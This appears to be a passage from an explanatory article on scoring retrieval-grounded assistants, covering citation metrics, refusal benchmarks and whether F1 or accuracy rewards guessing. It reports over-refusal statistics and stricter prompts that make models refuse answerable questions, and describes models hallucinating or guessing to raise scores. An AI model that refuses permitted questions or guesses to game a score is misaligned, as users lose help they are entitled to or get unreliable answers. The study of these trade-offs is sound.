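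Song and colleagues report that the correction narrowed the gap between their trained models and a baseline for four Llama models on ASQA, and put three other models ahead of the baseline. Their full results support the claim about the other three models only against a weak baseline. Phi-3.5-mini has a corrected F1 of 52.2% after their training, compared with 50.2% with only two worked examples in its prompt and 63.3% after training with FRONT, a competing method.

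FRONT's lead comes largely from answering nearly everything. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, FRONT answered 95% of the 948 ASQA questions, although the passages could answer only 610 of them. Song and colleagues' version answered 78%. Their version had slightly higher corrected recall when averaged over the questions each one answered, at 54.6% against 52.9%. FRONT still had the higher F1, at 63.2% against 59.8%, because it had more answers to add up. The correction removes the credit for individual claims from memory, but a system that answers too often can still get a higher F1.

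### Checking citations

Many assistants attach citations so that a claimant can look up each sentence in the handbook. But a citation is only weak evidence that a sentence is supported. In the PerplexityAI biographies that Min and colleagues examined, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well an answer's citations support its statements. In the version Song and colleagues use, citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited passages, read together. Citation precision is the share of citations that are not redundant. A citation is redundant if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the statement's other citations support it without that passage.

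Suppose the assistant writes "You must appeal in writing within 30 days". Passage 1 gives the deadline, passage 2 says that appeals must be in writing, and passage 3 is about savings.

| Passages cited | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the definition, although it looks wrong. Passage 3 is useless, but no other citation supports the statement, so the citation isn't redundant. Under this definition, citation precision detects redundant citations, and only citation recall detects a citation that fails to support its sentence. If each of a system's sentences has one citation, and half of the citations are good and half are useless, precision is 1, recall is 0.50 and the citation F1 is 0.67. If precision also required each citation's sentence to be supported, precision and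 F1 would both be 0.50.

Citation recall is also an unusual kind of recall because it divides by the number of statements the assistant made, as faithfulness does, so it can't show that the answer left out the deadline. Like Yin and colleagues' F1, the citation F1 mixes two kinds of item, in this case statements and citations.

Song and colleagues average the citation scores over answered questions only, so a system that answers very few questions can still score well. With two worked examples in its prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a citation F1 of 86.5% on ASQA but answered only 14 of the 948 questions. After Song and colleagues trained it, it answered 56% of them and had a citation F1 of 88.3%. FRONT answered 99% and had a citation F1 of 66.1%. Song and colleagues' overall Trust-Score averages citation F1 with the corrected F1 and a score for refusals, so the prompted Llama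 3 gets 39.4%.

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), annotators marked the smallest set of pages needed to answer each of 2,250 questions about a collection of 800 PDF files. Page F1 compares the pages a system cites with that set. If an answer needs two pages and the system cites one of them and two pages outside the set, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and page F1 is 0.40.

Unlike citation recall, page recall falls when the system misses evidence, because annotators list the required pages before the system answers. It is also stricter, since citing a page that states the same fact but isn't on the list counts as an error. About 83% of the questions need only one page, and for those a single extra citation cuts page F1 from 1 to 0.67. A second score measures only whether the system cited the right documents, so it can show when a wrong page came from the right document.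 None of these scores takes into account what the answer says about the cited pages.

Citation scores also can't show where a sentence came from. Suppose the assistant learned in training that appeals usually have a 30-day deadline, states that deadline without reading the handbook, and then cites a handbook passage that happens to agree. Citation recall and precision are both 1, and Song and colleagues' corrected recall also counts the claim, because the passages contain it. They acknowledge that their measure of memory use misses such cases.

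In one of their baselines, the model answered without documents, and a search program then attached the most similar passages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got a citation F1 of 28.0% on ASQA and about 8% on two other sets of questions, so citing after the fact usually failed there. Stronger models have memorised more facts, so their answers would presumably match the attached passages more often. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, six leading models were given the questions without the files and still answered 11.2% correctly on average. The researchers attributed about 3 points of that to luck on questions with two possible answers and the other 8 to memorised facts.

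As long as the assistant's memory matches the handbook, the answer is grounded, the citation leads to the rule, and the claimant is not harmed. The risk is that the office changes the rule and the assistant keeps giving the old one. An evaluator can test for this by changing the deadline from 30 to 45 days in a copy of the handbook and asking again. If the assistant still answers 30 days and cites the same passage, the passage contradicts the answer and citation recall falls to 0.

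## Scoring refusals to unanswerable and out-of-domain questions

An evaluator can also delete the 30-day deadline from the copy of the handbook. The assistant should then decline to say how long a claimant has to appeal, even if it learned the rule in training. Before its wording or citations matter, the assistant has to decide whether to answer. System A made both kinds of error in this decision, answering 20 of the 200 questions it should have refused and refusing 160 of the 800 it could have answered. Researchers call the second kind over-refusal.

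### Three grounds for refusal

The benefits office's assistant may have to refuse because the handbook lacks the answer, because the question is out of domain, or because the request is harmful. These three questions give one case of each:

| Question | About benefits? | Answer in the handbook? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I get help with the cost of a guide dog?" | Yes | No | Say that the handbook doesn't cover this, and refer the claimant to staff |
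| "How do I make lentil soup?" | No | No | Say what the assistant is for |
| "How do I hide my savings from your checks?" | Yes | Yes, it describes the checks | Decline to help |

A grader who looks only at the handbook would label the savings question answerable and count a refusal as an error, while one who looks only at the subject would expect an answer to the guide dog question. The labels also change for different reasons. If the office adds a page on guide dogs, that question becomes answerable, but the assistant should still refuse the other two.

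Putting all refusals into one class can hide a system's weakness on one type of question. Suppose that 150 of the office's 200 unanswerable questions are off-topic, such as questions about soup, and the other 50 are gap questions, which are about office matters the handbook doesn't cover. If all 20 of System A's unwanted answers were to gap questions, it refused every off-topic question but only 60% of the gap questions. Its overall refusal rate is 90%, and that would rise if the office added more off-topic questions to the test.

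A chatbot can also refuse correctly for the wrong reason. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* that a chatbot for Disney visitors will probably refuse to explain a financial crime because its documents don't cover the subject. Such a test shows little about how the chatbot handles harmful requests that its documents could help with.

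### SQuAD 2.0's rule for empty answers

SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, mixed the original SQuAD questions with new ones that can't be answered from the accompanying passage. On an unanswerable question, an empty answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. On an answerable question, an empty answer scores 0, and other answers get the usual exact match or word-overlap F1. The final score is the average over all questions.

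A system that always refuses therefore gets a score equal to the share of questions that are unanswerable, which would be 0.20 for System C on the office's test. If every grounded answer earned full marks and every hallucinated one earned nothing, System A would get 0.78 and System B 0.72.

But an answer written as a sentence rarely gets full marks for word overlap. The full sentence about the appeal deadline scored 0.33 against the reference "30 days". If all grounded answers scored 0.33, System A would get 0.38, System B 0.24 and System C still 0.20. One correct refusal would then count as much as three grounded answers, and System B, with 720 grounded answers, would barely beat a system that never answers. The rule suits SQuAD's short copied phrases much better than an assistant's full sentences.

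The refusal also has to be empty. "I can't find that in the handbook" would score 0 on every question unless the evaluator first converted it to an empty answer, and that requires deciding which responses are refusals.

### The grounded-refusal score

Song and colleagues score the decision separately from the content of the answer. They compute one F1 with "should be refused" as the positive class and another with "should be answered", then average the two:

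F1 for refusing = 2 × correct refusals / (all refusals + unanswerable questions)

F1 for answering = 2 × answerable questions answered / (all questions answered + answerable questions)

This is the version of macro F1 that averages the F1 scores of the two classes. For the three assistants it gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (correct ones) | 340 (180) | 0 (0) | 1,000 (200) |
| Answers (to answerable questions) | 660 (640) | 1,000 (800) | 0 (0) |
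| F1 for refusing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| F1 for answering | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Grounded-refusal score | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

With "grounded answer" as the positive class, Systems A and B had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.80. Their grounded-refusal scores differ much more because System B never refuses, so the half of its score that measures refusals is 0.

However, the score does not depend on what the answers contain. System A's 40 hallucinated answers to answerable questions count as correct because answering was the right decision. A system that invented answers to all 1,000 questions would get 0.44, the same as System B. One that refused the same questions as System A and invented answers to the rest would get 0.77. The name "grounded refusal" refers to the reason for refusing, so the score needs to be reported with a measure of faithfulness.

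The score also depends on the share of test questions that are answerable. If that share is a, always answering scores a / (1 + a) and always refusing scores (1 − a) / (2 − a). The table gives both scores as percentages for Song and colleagues' three test sets, alongside the result of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they trained.

| Test set | Answerable | Always refusing | Always answering | Trained Llama 3 |
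|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 610 of 948 | 26.28 | 39.15 | 65.49 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 295 of 1,000 | 41.35 | 22.78 | 70.73 |
| ELI5 (questions needing long answers) | 207 of 1,000 | 44.23 | 17.15 | 63.57 |

A system that answers every question scores about 40 on ASQA, but on ELI5 a score of 40 is worse than refusing every question. When Song and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their training data, two Llama models answered every ASQA question and their scores fell to 39.15. SQuAD 2.0's rule would create an even stronger incentive to refuse on ELI5, because a system that never answered would score 0.79.

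### How evaluators label a question as answerable

Only a fifth of the ELI5 questions count as answerable, partly because Song and colleagues label each question against the five passages the model received. The benefits office labels its questions against the whole handbook, so it counts a refusal as an error even if the model refused because the search program missed the right passage.

The choice can change the score considerably. Suppose the search missed the passage for 100 of the 160 answerable questions that System A refused, and found it for every answerable question that System A answered. Labelling against the passages makes those 100 refusals correct, reduces the number of answerable questions to 700, and raises the grounded-refusal score from 0.77 to 0.91, although the claimants get the same responses. Labels based on passages assess the language model more fairly, because it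 can't use passages it never received, but a buyer who wants to know how the whole assistant performs needs labels based on the documents.

Song and colleagues assign their labels automatically. Their program first searches the passages for the exact wording of a reference claim. If it finds a match, a second model checks whether the passage implies the claim. This check caught the passage in which 38 was the number of miles of trail, not the number of state parks. If there is no match, the program labels the question unanswerable and skips the second check. This saves computing time, but if a passage gave the number as "thirty-eight", the question would be labeled unanswerable, and a model that answered correctly from that passage would lose credit.

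*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) removes the answer to each question from the material given to the assistant, so there is no need to search for one. A language model breaks a set of documents into single facts and writes one question and answer from each. A filter then discards questions that overlap too much with others. For each remaining question, the evaluator gives the assistant material from only the other question-answer pairs, and the assistant should refuse to answer. Foo and colleagues used this method to build a test of 331 questions from four sets of Singapore government information, on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving.

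These questions are harder to refuse than requests for recipes, because they are on topic and the assistant gets related material. In one illustration, the model receives facts about other space missions and is asked which Apollo mission lasted longest. It answers Apollo 17, which is correct but comes from memory. The labels will be wrong if the filter misses text that answers the question. For example, if the benefits office removes the 30-day rule but leaves a sentence saying that a decision of 1 March can be appealed until 31 March, the question is still answerable. Removing facts also tests only how the assistant handles gaps in the documents, so the office would need other questions to test whether it keeps to its subject.

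### Questions outside the domain

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, tested that separately. They gave each language model 21 sets of instructions, each making it an assistant with a single purpose, such as booking medical appointments or helping bank customers. The instructions listed what the assistant should handle and what it should refuse. Each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose, written by GPT-5 and checked by three people, and 3,351 off-topic multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection.

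A Llama model also rewrote every exam question to make it look like part of the assistant's work. In one example, a request to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction became part of a compliance audit, in which the fraction was a customer's transaction. The researchers combine the results as follows:

refusal rate = (refusal rate on plain exam questions + refusal rate on disguised ones) / 2

combined score = 2 × acceptance rate × refusal rate / (acceptance rate + refusal rate)

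The acceptance rate is the share of questions within the assistant's purpose that it does not refuse. The formula is the harmonic mean of two recalls, one for each class, whereas F1 combines precision and recall. The proportion of off-topic questions in the test therefore doesn't affect the score. A system that always answers or always refuses gets 0. On the office's test, with all 200 unanswerable questions treated alike, System A would score 0.85 and Systems B and C would score 0.

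The table shows some of the results in English, in per cent.

| Model | Accepted within purpose | Refused, plain | Refused, disguised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
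| GPT-4o mini | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |

The flagship models of 2025 handled plain off-topic questions well, and two of them handled disguised ones nearly as well. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o mini have almost the same combined score, but Qwen-3 answered most of the disguised exam questions it should have refused, while GPT-4o mini refused to help a third of the customers it should have helped. A benefits office choosing between them would want to see the rates of these two errors separately.

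The combined score gives disguised questions the same weight as plain ones, although very few claimants will disguise a fractions exercise as an audit. The score on plain questions is the most relevant one for an office worried about ordinary mistakes, while both scores are relevant for an office worried about people using its assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot.

The labels for disguised questions are also less certain. The researchers had a model check that each rewritten question still asked for the same thing, and the average score was 98.55%. They argue that a question with unchanged content must still be off topic, but a new setting can make a calculation relevant to an assistant's purpose. "What is 8 and 2/4 as a decimal?" is off topic for a benefits office, but a claimant who needs the same conversion to enter her weekly working hours on a form could reasonably expect an answer.

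Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before responding, makes assistants more likely to answer off-topic questions. Their own figures are more mixed. Five of the seven Qwen-3 models they tested both ways did worse with reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 71.61 to 34.17. But the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 65.10 to 88.64, well above the 79.96 that they give as the best result for an open model. (Some of their Chinese and Hindi scores don't follow from the formula. The Chinese rates for Gemma-3 12B imply a combined score of 38.9, for instance, and the table has 13.90.)

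Testing each question in a fresh conversation may also overstate how reliably a model refuses. In a further test with a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.60% of plain exam questions when they came first, but only 52.99% of them after it had answered one disguised question.

### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) requires refusals to identify what is wrong with the question or passage. It starts from 100 questions that all the leading models tested could answer from a passage, then uses language models to introduce faults into the question or the passage with 176 strategies. The faults fall into six groups: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, a request for finer or broader detail than the passage gives, and a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each fault comes in three strengths. At the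 lowest, a competent reader can still answer, so the assistant should too. At the other two, the assistant should refuse and choose the code for the right reason.

The single-document test has 1,600 items, and a second test with several documents per question has 1,506. Several models had to approve every item unanimously, and an expert then approved 93.1% of a sample of 180. Among more than 30 model variants, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest "refusal accuracy" on single documents, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on multiple documents, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%.

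In these figures, a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure, so the models did not necessarily answer the remaining questions. This greatly lowers the score for questions that ask for the wrong level of detail. On single documents, the models refused these questions 94% of the time on average, but only 8% of their responses had the expected code, while 82% reported missing information. One example asks for a city's average income when the passage contains only two people's salaries, and "missing information" seems a reasonable description of the problem. Either code would serve a claimant well. The fault was more serious for ambiguous questions, because the models answered half of them.

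Measuring how accurately an assistant identifies its reason for refusing is useful to an operator who wants to handle refusals differently, for example by asking claimants to rephrase an ambiguous question and referring them to staff if the handbook contradicts itself. The answer-or-refuse decision is the better measure of whether the assistant refuses often enough.

A score for refusals also has to cover both the questions a model should refuse and those it should answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but refused over 60% of those it should have answered. Two thirds of the test items call for a refusal, so these rates give an F1 for refusing of at most 0.85, while a program that refused everything would get 0.80. The grounded-refusal score separates the two much more clearly, giving GPT-4o at most 0.69 and the program 0.40.

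Some of the apparent over-refusal may come from incorrect labels. In the paper's main example, a passage says that the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611. The question is when the company took control of India, and the expected answer is 1611. A foothold isn't control, so a careful assistant should refuse, but the test would count that refusal as an error. Choosing only questions that every leading model had answered "correctly" would not remove such cases, because it would keep those where all the models made the same unsupported inference.

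### The cost of stricter instructions

Operators who see too many unsupported answers usually start by telling the assistant to refuse more. Peng and colleagues measured the effect with UAEval4RAG, a program that writes unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. These requests lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, make no sense, ask a text-only system for something like a picture, raise safety concerns, or concern facts missing from the collection. For missing facts, the program writes questions from recent news stories on the collection's topics and checks that the most relevant stored passages don't answer them.

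They tried three prompts on 600 unanswerable requests and 500 answerable questions per collection. "Acceptable" in the table is the share of unanswerable requests that got a suitable response, and all figures are percentages.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| Stricter | 88.4 | 84.3 | 44.0 | 85.8 |
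| Strictest | 74.8 | 83.0 | 16.0 | 88.0 |

On TriviaQA, a collection of fairly easy trivia questions, the stricter prompt improved the handling of unanswerable requests by 31 points without reducing correctness. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, it lowered correctness by five points. The strictest prompt gained another two points on unanswerable requests but lost 28 points of correctness, because the system answered only a quarter of the questions it should have answered. The language models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

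Peng and colleagues calculate an overall score as 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable responses and advise users to choose their own weights. For MuSiQue, they publish scores of 62.78 for the default prompt and 86.54 for the stricter one, but the formula gives 52.81 and 56.54. The stricter prompt still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from about 24 points to about four. A system that always refused could score up to 30, so the strictest prompt's 37.60 looks very poor.

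Lei and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a line after each user message telling the model to forget the preceding text and focus on its instructions. Llama 3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.21% to 85.43%, and it still accepted 98.29% of the questions within its purpose. The same line raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions from 37.32% to 93.81% but lowered its acceptance of questions within its purpose from 96.67% to 56.57%, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another.

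Training can push a model too far as well. Song and colleagues tested their trained Llama 3 on ExpertQA, a set of expert-curated questions that it had not seen in training. It had a grounded-refusal score of 67.07, against 52.91 for GPT-4. The published scores, combined with the share of questions each model answered, imply that the passages could answer about 31% of the questions and that the two models behaved as follows:

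| | Trained Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions refused | 62% | 10% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 7% | 64% |

The Llama model scored higher mainly because most of the questions were unanswerable. In a benefits office where 80% of the questions are answerable, the same error rates would put GPT-4 ahead, with a grounded-refusal score of 0.64 to the Llama model's 0.48. An office should therefore calculate the score using its own share of answerable questions, as it would for a detector's F1.

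### Partial and hedged answers

So far, we have treated every response as either an answer or a refusal, but some questions call for both. Suppose a claimant asks, "How long do I have to appeal, and will you pay for my lawyer?" The handbook gives a 30-day deadline but doesn't mention legal costs. The best response gives the deadline and says that the handbook doesn't cover legal costs.

Song and colleagues would label this question answerable because one supported claim is enough, so refusing the whole question would count as an error. That is sensible, but an assistant that gave the deadline and then promised to pay for the lawyer would get the same credit for its decision as one that gave the deadline and said it had no information on legal costs. If the evaluator splits the question in two, the deadline becomes an answerable question and the legal costs an unanswerable one. The assistant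 that declined to answer about costs then gets both decisions right, and the one that promised to pay gets one wrong. Splitting takes more work, and as with splitting answers into claims, the evaluator must decide how small the parts should be. But it is the only way to give credit for refusing part of a question.

Hedged answers are hard to score even when the question has only one part. If the 30-day rule has been deleted, the assistant might reply, "The handbook gives no deadline, but it is usually 30 days." A grader who looks for a phrase such as "gives no deadline" will record a correct refusal, while one who checks claims will record a hallucinated answer. Song and colleagues define a refusal as a response with no claims, so they would count this reply as an answer.

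The wording of that rule affects the totals. Suppose 30 of System A's 180 correct refusals end with a guess of this kind. If the evaluator counts them as answers, the grounded-refusal score falls from 0.77 to 0.72, and the number of hallucinated answers rises from 60 to 90. Counting them as answers is safer for the benefits office, because a claimant who reads "usually 30 days" will probably act on it.

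A clarifying question is neither an answer nor a refusal. Peng and colleagues use the example "Is a pet allowed?", which a system can't answer without knowing where. They accept a refusal, a request for more detail, or a balanced reply that covers several possibilities. But for a request to see a photo, they accept only a statement that the system can't provide one. Muhamed and colleagues gave their models only two options, answering or issuing a refusal code, so a model that would normally ask which company the user meant couldn't.

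Underspecified requests were the hardest category for the systems Peng and colleagues tested. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, only 17% of the responses to them were acceptable, compared with 81% for questions about facts missing from the collection. Responses in this category are also the most subjective to score. Three of the researchers labelled 150 responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and the best of three language models agreed with their labels 84% of the time. Given disagreement on the other 16%, a difference of two or three points between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

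The benefits office could record each response as a full answer, a partial answer that admits the gap, a clarifying question or a refusal, and note separately whether it contains an unsupported claim. Anyone who later needs a single score can merge these categories to suit their purpose, but can't recover them from a spreadsheet that records only "answered" or "refused".

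## Whether F1 rewards guessing over refusing

Combining hallucinated answers and refusals into one score requires deciding how much worse a hallucinated answer is than a refusal. F1 penalizes hallucinated answers more heavily, so an unsure system can gain or lose by guessing, depending on how likely the guess is to be right.

Researchers have studied whether F1 rewards guessing over refusing mostly with tests of a language model's stored knowledge. The model gets a question and no documents, so in this section "hallucinated" means false rather than unsupported by a source.

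### SimpleQA's F-score

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduce SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (This is not the Wei behind F1@K.) Annotators wrote questions with a single indisputable answer and kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. A second annotator then had to reach the same answer independently. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions still have a fault, such as two valid answers.

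A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer still counts as an attempt, so "It is usually 30 days" would be correct if the deadline is 30 days and incorrect if it is 45.

With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n refusals, the share of all questions answered correctly is c / (c + i + n), and the share of attempted questions answered correctly is c / (c + i). The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

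F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

This is the benefits office's F1 on a test where every question is answerable. Other papers have reused it, including *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025).

### When a guess raises the score

Suppose a model is about to refuse a question and guesses instead. The denominator rises by 1 whether the guess is right or wrong, because a refusal adds 1 and any attempt adds 2. The numerator rises by 2 if the guess is right. Write D for the denominator before the guess and p for the chance of being right. The expected score after the guess is (2c + 2p) / (D + 1), which is higher than 2c / D if p is greater than c / D. Since c / D is half the F-score, a guess pays when

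p > F / 2.

The F-score can't exceed 1, so a guess that is at least 50% likely to be right always helps the score. Wei and colleagues prove this special case and credit Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, with pointing it out. Their main text limits it to models whose performance is below 50%, but the proof doesn't need that condition, and for such models the threshold is below 25%. The threshold falls with the F-score, so Claude 3 Haiku, which had an F-score of 8.2% on SimpleQA, would have gained from any guess with a better than 4% chance of being right.

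The same rule holds for the benefits office, where p is the chance that an answer is grounded. System A has an F1 of 0.82, so it gains from any guess with p above 41%. If it answered 100 of the questions it now refuses, and 45 of those answers were grounded, its F1 would rise from 0.822 to 0.827 and its hallucinated answers would rise from 60 to 115.

Changing β moves the threshold. With F-beta, a guess pays when

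p > Fβ / (1 + β²).

For System A, the threshold is 70% at β = 0.5 and 16% at β = 2. The threshold cannot exceed 1 / (1 + β²), which is 80% at β = 0.5. An office that wants its assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure would need a β below one third, and even then the threshold would depend on the assistant's own score.

### A fixed penalty for errors

Wei and colleagues also describe a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error costs a penalty, L. A guess then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, so it pays when

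p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is the same for every system, however good or bad. Setting L to 0 gives plain accuracy, under which every guess pays.

The table applies this to the three assistants, dividing the points by the 1,000 questions.

| Penalty L | Guess pays above | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0 |
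| 3 | 75% | 0.42 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.06 | −1.80 | 0 |

System B beats System A when L is below about 0.55 and loses when L is higher. To see why, suppose that System B is System A with refusals switched off. It then gives the same 660 answers plus 340 more, of which 120 are grounded and 220 hallucinated. About 35% of the extra answers are grounded, which is the threshold when L is about 0.55. System B has a slightly lower F1 because 35% is also below System A's F1 threshold of 41%.

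At an L of 3, System B scores worse than System C, which refuses everything. That seems right for an office where a wrong deadline harms a claimant three times as much as a right one helps her. Unlike F1, the penalty also distinguishes System C from a system that invents every answer, which would score −L.

The choice of L is subjective, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. At their example of L = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above 0, and none of the models they tested in 2024 did.

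### Two comparisons of real models

F1's threshold explains why it sometimes favours the model that guesses more and sometimes the one that guesses less. The first pair of SimpleQA results below comes from Wei and colleagues, and the second comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Refused (%) | F-score | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
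| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 0.38 | −0.23 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.51 |

GPT-4o attempted 34 more questions in every hundred than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got about 9 more right, a 27% success rate on the extra questions. That is above the 17.5% needed to improve on Claude's F-score, so GPT-4o scored higher despite giving far more wrong answers. A penalty of more than 0.38 per wrong answer would put Claude ahead.

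o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, but it attempted 51 more questions per hundred to get those two extra correct answers, a success rate of 4%. Extra attempts raise the F-score only if more than 15% of them succeed, so o4-mini ranks lower on F-score. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would also put it behind.

F1 therefore discourages wild guesses and rewards moderately good ones. It is a clear improvement on accuracy, but no one chose how good a guess must be before F1 rewards it.

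### Stating the penalty in the question

Accuracy is still usually the main score reported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, that this is one reason models continue to make things up. A model that learns to predict text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no errors. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to refuse, but it would then lose points on any test that treats a refusal as a wrong answer.

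They looked at ten evaluations from influential leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. They propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the prompt might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so the model should refuse if it is less than 50% sure. Evaluators can then repeat the test with different penalties and see whether the model adjusts.

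Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and refuses if it finds the answers inconsistent. The table shows results without and with the safeguard, using prompts that contained nothing about scoring. The error rates and F-scores are calculated from their published scores, which are rounded to two decimal places.

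| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | F-score | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.44 → 0.44 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude. Accuracy fell for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The F-score hardly changed, and it fell for Grok 4. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard helped every model.

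With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including L = 0, where Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. But at L = 0 the prompt did not allow refusals, so the safeguard chose the better of two answers instead. The rise in accuracy is therefore not surprising, and it doesn't show that refusing more can raise accuracy.

Without the safeguard, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models remained overconfident. Even when told the penalty was 3 or 9, they had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

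Kalai and colleagues also reran the two smaller OpenAI models. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It had scored lower under the first prompt because it refused more often, rather than because it knew less.

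The experiment was limited to one set of questions and the models' default settings, and the safeguard takes three model calls where an ordinary answer takes one. The experiment shows which procedure would score higher but doesn't measure how much leaderboards have influenced the way developers train models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model could do well with open rubrics and still guess too much in ordinary use. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI.

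### Risk-coverage curves

The scores so far each describe a system at one level of caution, while a risk-coverage curve describes it at every level. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and moves the cut-off between answering and refusing down the list. Coverage here means the share of questions the system answers, not the coverage of a collection of stored answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision.

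Suppose the benefits office does this for System A. The row with 660 answers is System A as it stands, the next row adds the 100 guesses from the earlier example, and the last row is System B.

| Answers given | Grounded | Coverage | Risk | F1 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 392 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.653 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 660 | 600 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.822 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
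| 760 | 645 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.827 | 0.53 | −0.39 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.800 | 0.44 | −1.80 |

F1 is highest at 760 answers, the score with a penalty of 1 is highest at 660, and the score with a penalty of 9 is highest at 400. The system is the same in every row, so a buyer who compares two assistants at one setting each may be comparing how cautious their developers made them, and an operator can often change that.

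A system whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better for any penalty L, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on L. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, but that average includes levels of coverage at which no office would run the system.

Drawing the curve also requires a confidence figure for every answer, and a chatbot normally gives only text. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. For the best model, o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the accuracy, but asking 100 times takes a lot of compute.

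### The Refusal Index

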